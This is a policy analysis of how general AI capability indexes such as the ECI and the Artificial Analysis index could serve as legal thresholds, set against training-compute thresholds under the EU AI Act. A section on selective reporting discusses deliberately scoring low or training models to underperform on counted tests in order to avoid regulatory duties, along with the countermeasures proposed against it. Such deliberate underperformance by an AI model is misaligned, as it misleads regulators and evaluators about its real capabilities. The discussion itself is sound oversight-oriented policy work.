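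The speed of the index still doesn't decide the outcome of these assessments. In every one, Anthropic gave the most weight to its staff's experience that the model could not replace researchers. It has added one fixed standard for that judgement, an internal test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the causes of real problems that Anthropic's engineers once solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that, and slightly below Opus 5, even though it was ahead of Opus 5 on the AECI.

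Anthropic published METR's outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 alongside its own. METR looked at the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, questioned Anthropic about its abilities and ran a few tests itself. It suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview, which they put at fourfold. An overestimate would strengthen Anthropic's case that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress. But the model's results in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible were consistent with an above-trend rise in some AI research skills, although METR thought Anthropic might have trained it for similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on tests that required more judgement, and METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

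## Ways to fix a policy threshold on a changing index

Suppose a government had adopted a rule in June 2026 covering every AI model that scored at least 55 on the AA index. The rule would have applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis had just scored at 55 on version 4.1. In September OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed its score as 61.2 on version 4.1.1. Within a week, Artificial Analysis had moved the index to version 4.3, on which Astra had the highest score, 53. The rule would no longer have applied to Astra or any other model.

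The 61.2 is OpenAI's figure, but it is consistent with what Artificial Analysis published at the time. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* repeats Artificial Analysis's early summary, which said Astra performed similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol on the index. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9. OpenAI's figure of 63.1 for Claude Opus 5 also agrees with the 63 that Artificial Analysis announced in August.

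Seven models have published scores on both the old and the new tests:

| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −13.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 38 | −17 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | −16 |

(The old scores of GPT-5.5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro are from version 4.1, and the update to 4.1.1 moved most models by less than a point. The 38 comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5 (Xhigh)* in October, which names no version but lists the tests of version 4.3.)

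Version 5.0 then raised Astra's score to 57, so the rule would have applied to it again. Astra would have gone from covered to exempt and back in about two months, although OpenAI had not changed it. In November, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* still listed 57 for the model's max effort setting, but only 52 for medium, the default setting, which would not have met the threshold.

### Five rules with the same starting point

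A limited search found no published proposal by a researcher or official to use the ECI or the AA index as a regulatory threshold. The five rules in the next table are therefore options for analysis, not existing proposals. All five would have set the threshold at 55 in June 2026. The last column applies them to the twelve models whose scores Artificial Analysis gave when it announced version 4.3.

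| Rule | Line on version 4.3 | Models covered in September |
|---|---|---|
| 55 on the current version | 55 | none |
| 55 on version 4.1, frozen | no line, since the old tests still apply | 5 of the 6 with a score on the old tests |
| At least as capable as GPT-5.5 | 38 | 10 of 12 |
| 55, converted at each revision | about 41 | 8 of 12 |
| Within 5 points of the top score | 48 | 5 of 12 |

Any threshold should classify the same model the same way over time, use a measure that still tells frontier models apart, and correspond to a level of risk. The choice of rule mostly affects the first two requirements. The problem of risk is much the same for all five rules, so it comes after them.

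### A number on the current version

Applying the threshold to the current version of the index is the simplest rule to write, and it keeps differences between models visible. For example, Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.3 points on version 4.1.1 and by 6 on version 4.3.

However, the same model can be covered one month and exempt the next, as the opening example shows. A government could prevent this by permanently setting each model's status on release day, but equally capable models could then be treated differently. Astra would stay covered because it scored 61.2 at launch, while an equally capable model released a week later would score 53 and be exempt.

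The ECI suits this rule much better, because its refits usually move old scores by only a fraction of a point. Only a change of anchor models, which Epoch AI has left open as a possibility, would disrupt an ECI threshold as much as a new version of the AA index disrupts a threshold on that index.

### A number on a frozen version

The obvious remedy is to write "55 on version 4.1" into the rule and keep running the old tests. Astra would then get roughly the same score in 2030 as in 2026.

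Keeping the tests the same takes some work, because the AI models that grade some of them must also stay the same. Version 4.1 used GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview as graders, and Artificial Analysis replaced all three in August. Anyone can download and keep the Qwen model, but a regulator who wanted the original graders would depend on OpenAI and Google to keep offering the other two.

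A frozen version also becomes worse at distinguishing the best models as their benchmark scores approach the maximum. In OpenAI's table, six recent models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, which had a weight of 6% in version 4.1. A perfect score would raise Astra's total by only about a quarter of a point.

Saturation only partly explains why Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on the old version. Astra leads by six points on the new one, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the details behind that gap. About two points come from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra leads by 19 percentage points at a weight of 10%. Another two come from Astra's lower hallucination rate (51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol), at a weight of 5%.

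But avoiding invented answers already had a weight of 4% in version 4.1.1, where the same improvement added 1.6 points. Astra must have lost most of that lead on other tests, probably including GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which its rating was about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The weight of GDPval-AA fell from 20% in the old version to 10% in the new one. Freezing a version therefore also freezes someone's mid-2026 view of how much professional work should count.

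How much saturation matters depends on where the threshold is. If the threshold is 55 and the frontier is at 65, the old tests only have to separate models near 55. They don't have to separate the frontier models from each other, because the rule covers them all. Saturation becomes a serious problem if the threshold has to be near the top of the scale, or if lawmakers later want to add a second, higher one.

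A milder way to freeze the ECI would be to fix the difficulty and slope of every benchmark already in it and use those values to score all later models, much as Epoch already does for the index's mathematics and software versions. Epoch could still add new benchmarks, estimating each one's difficulty on the existing scale, so the index wouldn't saturate and old scores wouldn't change.

Freezing difficulty estimates prevents Epoch from correcting mistakes in them. Early estimates of a new benchmark's difficulty tend to be too high. If Epoch froze an estimate that was 10 points too high, a model with scores on that benchmark and four equally informative ones would have an ECI that was permanently 2 points too high, equal to about seven weeks of progress at the frontier.

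### At least as capable as a named model

A rule can also name a model instead of a number. "At least as capable as GPT-5.5" meant a score of at least 55 on version 4.1 of the index and at least 38 on version 4.3. Astra meets the threshold on both versions, so the revision that changed its result under the first rule does not change it under this one.

A threshold of 150 on the ECI is already tied to GPT-5, because Epoch defines that model's score as 150. Naming GPT-5 in the rule would be safer than writing "150", because the rule would still refer to the same model if Epoch changed its anchors.

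A threshold defined by a reference model has to specify that model's effort setting. When GPT-5.5 came out in April, it led the AA index by 3 points at its highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). At medium effort it tied with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A rule covering models that score at least as high as GPT-5.5 would therefore have included both rivals if it specified medium effort, but not if it specified the highest setting.

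The reference model also needs a score on every new version of the index, and models are soon replaced. By 23 November, less than three months after Astra's release, Artificial Analysis had marked it as deprecated and recommended its successor. Astra still had an index score, but the summary on Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5* page, which also carries a deprecation notice, gives that model's price and context window and no index score. If a developer withdraws the reference model before anyone has run it on the new tests, the rule has no threshold on the new version. This is less of a risk with the ECI, which can keep using an old model's existing scores.

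Models close to the reference can still move above or below it when the index is revised. A rule with MiMo-V2.5-Pro as its reference would have begun to cover DeepSeek V4 Pro when version 4.1 reversed their order. Statistical noise can also affect which models a rule covers. Suppose two models have an ECI of 151, one with a 90% range from 150.2 to 151.8 and the other with a range from 148 to 154. If the errors follow a bell curve, the first has a 98% chance of being more capable than GPT-5 and the second a 71% chance. A rule for models that are "probably" above GPT-5 would cover both, but a rule that required 95% certainty would exclude the second because testers knew less about it.

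A more basic limit is that the reference model has to exist, so a government can't name one to set a threshold above today's frontier. On the ECI, it could instead set a threshold of 170, which means "as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet", although the meaning of that distance depends on the assumed shape of the curves. The AA index doesn't allow this, because each revision stretches its scale. A threshold of "ten points above GPT-5.5" would have exempted Astra on version 4.1.1, where Astra was about 6 points above GPT-5.5, and covered it on version 4.3, where the gap was 15.

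Any rule based on a fixed level of capability, including a score on a frozen version of the index, covers more models over time because that level gets cheaper to reach. In April, GPT-5.5 was the best model on the AA index. By September, OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna had the same score as GPT-5.5 on version 4.3 (38) and cost $0.18 per task, compared with $2.63 for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 42.

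Whether this growth in coverage is a fault depends on why the government chose the threshold. If a model with GPT-5.5's abilities is dangerous, a cheap one is at least as dangerous as an expensive one, and the rule should cover it. But if GPT-5.5 was only a stand-in for "the most advanced models", the rule will soon apply mostly to models the government didn't mean to cover.

### A number converted at every revision

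The next option is to keep the number but link each new version to the old one and publish the new equivalent. Applied to the seven models in the first table, linear linking gives

version 4.3 score = 45.4 + 1.25 × (old score − 58.6)

The formula converts the old threshold of 55 to about 41. GPT-5.5, the model whose score set the threshold, scored 38 on the new version, so the converted rule would not cover it. The formula also gives Astra a 49, four points below its actual score.

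Other reasonable methods give other lines. Taking the average fall of the five strongest models, 11.8 points, from 55 gives 43. Following GPT-5.5 alone gives 38. These may look like small differences, but they decide whether the rule covers six of the twelve models, eight or ten:

| Method of conversion | New line | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Follow GPT-5.5 | 38 | 10 |
| Linear linking through seven models | 41 | 8 |
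| Average fall of the five strongest models | 43 | 6 |

Converting the threshold at each revision of the index lets the tests stay hard and keeps the threshold in roughly the same place. But somebody has to choose a formula each time, knowing which companies' models each formula would put over the threshold. A government could limit the room for argument by fixing the formula and the list of linking models in advance, though that wouldn't help when a revision shifts models' scores by different amounts.

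Refitting the ECI is a form of continuous conversion. The equation and anchors are already in place, so nobody has to choose a formula after seeing the results, which is much of the ECI's appeal for a long-lasting rule.

### A distance from the frontier

The last rule sets the threshold relative to the best model's score. For example, it might apply to every model within 7 ECI points of that score, which is about six months of progress at the recent rate.

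This is the only one of the five rules likely to keep covering few models. It also directs attention to the newest models, which people know least about because they have had little time to find out what those models can do. The index stays useful as long as its owner keeps adding harder tests.

Its coverage of existing models changes by design. When Claude Fable 5.1 led the ECI with 164, the line would have been at 157, and GPT-5.5, at 158.7, would have been covered. OpenAI's release of Astra, which scored 166, would have raised the line to 159 and exempted the company's older GPT-5.5.

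The rule also puts no limit on what an exempt model can do. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, the line will be at about 173 in September 2027, above Astra, and at about 187 in September 2028. A model could then score 21 points higher than Astra, a bigger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and still be exempt. If some level of ability makes a model dangerous, the rule stops covering models at that level about six months after the frontier passes it, which is also when cheaper and open-weight models begin to reach it.

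On the AA index, even a model's distance from the leader changes between versions. GPT-5.6 Sol was 4.8 points behind the leader on version 4.1.1 and 6 behind on version 4.3, so a rule covering models within five points of the leader would have covered it only on the older version. Version 5.0 widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12, so the same rule would no longer have covered any open-weight model.

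A government could combine a moving line with a fixed one, and cover any model that is within 7 points of the top score or has an ECI of at least 166. This keeps the threshold from rising without limit. But once the frontier passes 173, which would take about six months at the current rate, the fixed line is the lower of the two and the moving line has no effect. The rule then works like "at least as capable as Astra" and covers a growing number of models, as that rule does.

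A rule could also use how fast the index rises instead of its level, as Anthropic's safety assessments do. Such a trigger tracks the pace of progress and doesn't classify individual models.

### Whether the line marks a level of risk

None of the five rules can establish how an index value relates to risk. Someone has to do that by other means, and a stable rule can at best preserve the relationship.

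Models with similar index scores can differ widely in cyber capability. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on version 4.1.1 of the index. OpenAI tested both on an internal set of software flaws from the previous three months, which were too recent for either model to have seen much about them in training. Astra turned 39.0% of the flaws into working attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol turned 5.5%. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Experts found that without production safeguards, Astra could exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended browsers and operating systems.

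A threshold of 62 on version 4.1.1 would have covered Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 but not Astra. Yet Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into attacks, while the three Claude models scored between 22.0% and 30.4%. OpenAI compiled these figures, and the conditions may have differed between models, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that the general score identifies the strongest attacker among these four models.

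Lowering the threshold to 55 would have included Astra, along with every other model in OpenAI's comparison. A threshold that low can only select models for closer testing, and more specific tests are then needed to identify the dangerous ones.

The named-model rule has a modest advantage because people can study the model it names. Experts can try to misuse the model and look for real harm after its release, so the government at least knows what one model at that level can do. If the threshold is only a number, somebody has to find a model at that level first. Evidence for a threshold set at a distance from the frontier goes out of date every time the threshold moves.

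### The AGI score by the same standard

The AGI score has a fixed human standard, so a threshold of, say, 60% should mean the same in 2026 and 2030.

In practice, the index's tests also need replacing. Suppose a new model earns exactly 60 points, including both points for deduction. If graders later switched to a harder deduction test and gave the model only one point, its score would fall to 59 and the rule would no longer cover it.

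Unlike an index, a human standard can link old tests to new ones, because the same group of adults could take both. If they averaged 80% on the old test and 60% on the new one, the graders could adjust the pass mark accordingly, without needing access to old AI models such as GPT-5.5, which may not be available in 2030. But this requires results from a real group of people, which the AGI score still lacks.

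In June 2026, Artificial Analysis used human performance as the reference point for one test, GDPval-AA, and set it at a rating of 1000. GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1531, so the AI judges should prefer its work to the human work in about 95% of comparisons. By October, Artificial Analysis had tied the scale to an AI model instead, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The company may have picked 1600 to keep the old ratings roughly in place, but the test no longer has a fixed human score that a rule could use.

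The AGI score's maximum wouldn't matter much for a threshold of 60%, just as saturation matters little for a low threshold on a frozen index. But a total of 60% is no better a guide to risk than a score of 55 on the AA index.

### What people have proposed

The published proposals closest to an index threshold share some of its aims but use other measures. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants the US Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a "dynamic" definition of frontier models in consultation with industry. It argues that the definitions in different laws may diverge and complicate AI governance. It points out that the EU's AI Act already describes high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, with no fixed figure, which is the same idea as a threshold based on distance from the frontier.

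However, the think tank wants the definition to be based on capabilities relevant to the risks the laws are meant to address. A general index would be "dynamic" but would not meet that condition. The Cyber ECI would come closer, since it measures one such capability.

AI companies' own safety policies have also mostly used specific capabilities. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability thresholds as the most common kind so far and sets out an alternative based on outcomes. A company first lists outcomes it considers intolerable, then works out scenarios in which someone could use a model to bring them about. It tests whether the model would make such a scenario possible when nothing else would. The Forum argues that many AI abilities have both good and bad uses, while the scenarios are durable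 enough to test against for years. This approach handles changing tests differently from all five index rules. A company can replace every test and keep the threshold, because the threshold describes a harm. The drawback is that somebody has to judge whether the new tests show that the model has crossed it.

At least one proposal would have used a model's score on a single benchmark, MMLU, as one of several criteria, any of which could have brought the model under regulation. In an online discussion of the plan, a commenter called Bleys objected that the benchmark would very quickly go out of date, and expected Meta's freely available Llama models to pass 80% on it within six months. Bleys preferred a training-cost threshold of about $10 million, with scheduled yearly reductions as training got cheaper.

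This objection applies only partly to an index, because harder tests can be added when old ones saturate. Ordinary models would still catch up with a fixed threshold, though. A cost threshold has another advantage over any index, because a developer can estimate the cost before training, while an index score requires a finished model. Its weakness is that the same money buys a more capable model every year, so Bleys's figure would have to keep falling.

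*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which combined an expert survey with a public consultation, found general agreement that there should be several types of threshold, each for its own purpose. One might be used to decide whether a model needs further scrutiny, and another whether its developer must add protections or pause development. Participants thought the thresholds should use different metrics, including model capabilities, training compute and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. They also agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. On this view, an index threshold would be one of several triggers. It is best suited to deciding whether a model needs further scrutiny, because an error there would lead to either an unnecessary test or a missed one, and another trigger may still catch a missed test.

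## Whether a regulator could run an index-based threshold

An existing law, the European Union's AI Act, could accommodate an index threshold. It puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk". These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

In the European Commission's official text, *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged by suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". The EU also presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations.

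*Article 3* of the European Commission's text defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law therefore combines a moving standard with a fixed number. Read strictly, the definition covers only the leading model and its equals, although the plural "models" could include a larger group.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the reasoning. It describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability when the law took effect, and says any threshold or benchmark should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. There is good reason to expect a general index to predict generality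 and capabilities, but much less reason to expect it to predict systemic risk.

The European Commission can also designate a model individually, even if its training compute is below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's training data, number of users, autonomy and available tools. The Commission also mentions evaluations of the model's capabilities, so an index value could probably serve as evidence for a designation without any change to the law.

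According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a company whose model is above the compute threshold can also contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk. The company bears the burden of proof. Under Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, the Commission must reject arguments the company can't substantiate.

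On 27 July 2026, Article 51 still had the threshold of 10²⁵ and named no benchmark. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a few days later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In late August, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

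### An index designed for the AI Act

In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to apply the rules for general-purpose models. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), proposes a threshold based on its own index rather than the ECI or the AA index. The views in it are the three experts' own, and the Commission has not endorsed their method.

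They use principal components analysis, the method Burnham used to find "Claudiness", but keep only the first component, which they interpret as general capability. From results for 33 models on four benchmarks, the method produces a weight for each benchmark. A model's index value is the sum of its weighted benchmark scores, minus 5.25. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the sum works out as follows:

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's score | Weight × score |
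|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |
| **Sum** | | | **6.23** |

Each benchmark score ranges from 0 to 1. MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval tests programming. GPT-4o's index value is the weighted sum of its scores minus 5.25, which comes to about 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights.

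Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as the reference model to illustrate how a threshold would work. Nine of the 33 models score at least 0.99 and would count as having high-impact capabilities. But Hobbhahn and colleagues think OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. Their table includes neither, but it does include an early version of o1. Using that version as the reference would cut the number of covered models from nine to two.

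The index can establish whether one model is about as capable as another, but its formula can't determine which reference is right. The proposal leaves that choice to the authority that enforces the law, which must decide how far down the ranking "the most advanced models" extends.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. They would remove a benchmark once the three best models were within one percentage point of its maximum. This is a strict definition of saturation. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond in September 2026, when leading models scored between about 93% and 96%. The proposal would keep it in the index unless the regulator decided that faulty questions made a perfect score impossible and lowered the maximum.

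Cost is another constraint. As a rough guide, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too expensive if one run costs more than $1,000 or takes a skilled person more than three days. Today's harder tests can exceed the dollar limit. At list prices, Claude Fable 5.2's output on the nine evaluations in the AA index would cost about $11,000, an average of $1,200 per evaluation. The proposed solution is to run only part of an expensive test, such as 50 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For a model that solves half the tasks, this raises the typical sampling error from about 2 percentage points to 7.

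### A stable ranking can hide an unstable threshold

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on the data. They measured agreement with the original ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Tau was 0.97 after they added random errors of about 2.5 percentage points to every benchmark score, and at least 0.91 whichever single benchmark they removed. They call the method robust enough for practical purposes but describe the tests as preliminary.

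However, a threshold depends on individual scores as well as the overall order. With the weights above, errors of 2.5 percentage points on all four benchmarks produce a typical error in the index of

0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) ≈ 0.13

Mistral Large, from November 2024, scored 0.94, just below the threshold. If the threshold stayed at 0.99, errors of this size would put the model over it about a third of the time. The ranking of 33 models can therefore be almost perfectly stable while the legal status of a model near the threshold is highly uncertain.

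### Training compute as the first filter

The main alternative to an index is training compute, which the law already uses. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that it is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve closer scrutiny. Training compute tends to rise with capability, is easy to calculate, and can be estimated before training starts. An outside party, such as the company that supplies the computers, can check the figure without learning how the model works.

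A company can easily calculate in advance whether a training run will cross a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so reaching the threshold would take about 1,000 of them running for a year.

A model has no index score until someone tests it. A developer could test unfinished versions during training, but the final score would still arrive late. By then the developer may have used the model internally for months, and thieves may have had a chance to steal it. Heim and Koessler therefore reject capability tests as a first filter, at least for now, even though they consider capability a better indicator of risk than compute.

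| | Training compute | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| When a value is available | As an estimate, before training | After testing |
| Easiest way to stay under the threshold | Train with less compute | Do badly on the tests or avoid them |
| What goes out of date | How much capability the compute buys | The tests |
| Models it tends to miss | Efficiently trained models | Specialised models |

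Compute also has measurement problems. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that no standard method exists for measuring it, but think the details matter little because the compute used for the largest models grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a twofold error equals only six months of growth.

Deciding which training to count is harder. One proposal would leave out the fine-tuning that follows the main training run, on the grounds that it usually adds only about 1% to the total. But the same proposal cites estimates that improvements made after the main run can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. The EU's recital counts both the main run and the fine-tuning. The choice matters more now than in 2024 because reasoning models gain much of their extra ability after the main run.

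The most serious weakness of a compute threshold is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If it halved every year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations three years later with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations and stay far below the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept this but expect the change to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust.

The table in Hobbhahn and colleagues' study suggests how large the effect can be, even between models of similar age. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52. The names give each model's size in billions of parameters (the values a model learns), so Meta's model is 5.6 times as large. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training data, so Alibaba built the higher-scoring model with less compute unless it used at least 5.6 times as much data. With GPT-4o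 as the reference, the index would cover Alibaba's model and leave out Meta's.

It is unclear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. To keep covering the same capability, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. But Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise it, for example if models just above the threshold turn out to be fairly harmless, or if the rules start to burden small companies. The EU's definition gives another reason to raise it, because the most advanced models use more compute every year. A regulator with only a compute figure has to guess the combined effect of these factors. An index would at least show which models had matched a chosen reference.

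Heim and Koessler's argument about timing is convincing for the first filter but is a weaker argument against adding a second. They suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models. Governments have so far mostly relied on compute, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes as the common initial metric. A US executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until the government rescinded the order in January 2025.

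### Selective reporting and the incentive to score low

Developers usually want their models to score well, but a threshold that brings extra duties gives them a reason to want lower scores, at least on the tests that count toward it. Safeguards against exaggerated scores don't necessarily prevent understated ones.

Epoch AI uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect of selective reporting, but it offers no similar remedy for training models to do well on particular benchmarks.

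Independent scores correct for selective reporting better when a model has more of them. Suppose a developer has eight equally informative results for a model, and the model's level varies between tests with a standard deviation of 4 ECI points. If the developer publishes only the best four, the ECI will be about 2.9 points too high on average, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. Four more results from Epoch, on other tests, would halve the error. A developer that wanted to avoid a threshold could instead publish the worst four, which would make the ECI too low by the same amount.

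Writing a metric into law makes developers more tempted to train for it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) uses "specification overfitting" to mean that a system improves on a specified metric but gets worse at its main task or at other requirements. It reviews 74 papers that measured an extra requirement, such as fairness. In 62 of them, the researchers also tried to improve the metric, but 59 of the 74 gave no advice on how developers should use it. The review covers requirements that a system is supposed to meet, whereas developers may want to stay under a capability threshold. In both cases, the score can change without a matching change in what the regulator cares about.

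To address deliberate underperformance, Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch cheating. They also expect reputation to help, since a low score makes a product look weak. If the regulator got a much better result than the developer did using the developer's stated method, the regulator's result would count.

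Reputation is a weaker safeguard if a company can advertise one score and report another. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the AA index at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, and both results are genuine. To address this, a rule could use the highest score anyone has obtained under acceptable conditions, including scores the company advertises.

Withheld models are the hardest case for an outside index maker. For example, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview has no general ECI because too few general results exist. The Commission, however, can now evaluate a model itself without waiting for its release. It also has reason not to rely on voluntary cooperation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that X has signed only its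 safety and security chapter.

### Faulty tests and different harnesses

An honestly reported score can still be wrong if the test contains errors. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose MMLU-Pro over the original MMLU partly because MMLU contains incorrect answers, and they warn that GPQA Diamond may too. Epoch lists FrontierMath and its corrected second version as separate benchmarks, which is sensible for research, but a regulator would also have to decide what happens to a model that crossed the threshold because of its score on the uncorrected version.

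A testing problem could easily decide a legal question, as the study's own data show. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, ranked third from last among the 33 models, with a score of −2.66. DeepSeek-V3, from the same company, ranked fifth with 1.83. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 did badly because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer, and they stress that the table is only a demonstration.

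The proposal to save money by not running every test on weak models would have made the mistake harder to notice. Testing would start with MMLU-Pro and stop if a model scored below 65%. R1 scored 49.9%, so it would have been exempt after a single test. The 65% is only illustrative, but any cut-off that stops testing early can make one faulty run the final result.

Another entry looks wrong in the opposite direction. Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, is listed at 73.3% on MATH level 5, far above GPT-4o's 47.6%, but at only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. The MATH score may be one of the few missing results that the researchers filled in statistically. A regulator would need people to check for such anomalies before the scores had legal effect.

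The effect of the harness can be just as large at the frontier. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. If that benchmark had a weight of 10% in an average like the AA index, the choice of harness would move Astra's total by 3.7 points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models.

The right harness depends on the threshold's purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer to test every model with the same fairly simple set-up because they need only the differences between models, not each model's best performance. This fits the EU's definition, which compares models with each other. But if a regulator is worried about what people could do with a model, the better harness is more relevant, because users can build or buy one too. Testing every model both ways would serve both purposes at about twice the cost.

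### Who should compute the score

Epoch AI publishes the ECI's method and code, so a company that disagreed with its score could repeat the calculation. But Epoch is not fully independent of developers, since Google DeepMind funded the paper by Ho and colleagues that set out the method, and the index includes Google's models. This is not evidence of bias, but Epoch chooses the benchmarks, so a regulator would want those choices and any funding from developers to be public.

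Artificial Analysis runs its tests under common conditions, which makes its scores easier to compare, but it is a private company that can change its index whenever it wants. Private material makes up 60% of version 5.0 of the index. This helps protect the tests from being used in training, but it also prevents a company from checking why its model crossed a threshold.

A developer knows its models best and can test them before anyone else, but it also has the most to gain from the result. Anthropic's internal index relies heavily on tests that outsiders can't see, and the company has changed which models it counts as the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let developers calculate their own scores, but only with public tests, exact instructions and the possibility that the regulator will repeat the work. Under those conditions, self-assessment is reasonable for most models but less suitable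 for the few that score close to the threshold.

Roth and colleagues question whether leaving technical standards to outside bodies, as the EU often does, gives citizens enough protection and developers enough legal certainty. A metric can determine who pays a fine or wins a liability claim, and its effects are harder to predict for AI than for other products. Adopting an outside index would raise the same question, since Epoch could bring a company under new duties by adding a benchmark.

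A public body would be easier to hold to account. The Commission could choose the tests with advice from its scientific panel of 60 experts, publish its reasons and hear objections before a score took legal effect. It could still use Epoch's code or pay an outside company to run the tests.

The main drawback is that updates would be slow. The Commission would add benchmarks through delegated acts, to which the European Parliament and member state governments can object. Repeating this procedure every six months would be demanding, and the AA index has changed its tests about every two months. A single act could instead specify who chooses the tests, how they calculate the scores, which model is the reference and how a company can appeal. The scores could then change without a new act, if EU law allows the Commission to leave that much unspecified.

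### A score that leads only to closer testing

The case for an index is stronger if crossing the threshold leads only to closer testing. Including a model by mistake then wastes some time and money. Hobbhahn and colleagues' index would be too imprecise for a regulator to use in deciding whether a company may sell Mistral Large, but it could easily justify testing the model further.

A filter can also include a margin of safety for error, which Raman and colleagues recommend building into thresholds. With GPT-4o as the reference and a typical error of 0.13, a margin of twice that error would lower the threshold from 0.99 to 0.73. The filter would then cover 12 of the 33 models instead of 9, so the regulator would have three more to examine.

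Using the ECI, the regulator could examine every model whose uncertainty range reaches the threshold. GPT-5.5 Pro has an ECI of 161.7 and a range up to 164.9, so a threshold of 164 would cover it. This rule would also give developers a reason to release more results, since releasing few would usually widen the range and make an examination more likely. A large model with no score could be included automatically because of its training compute.

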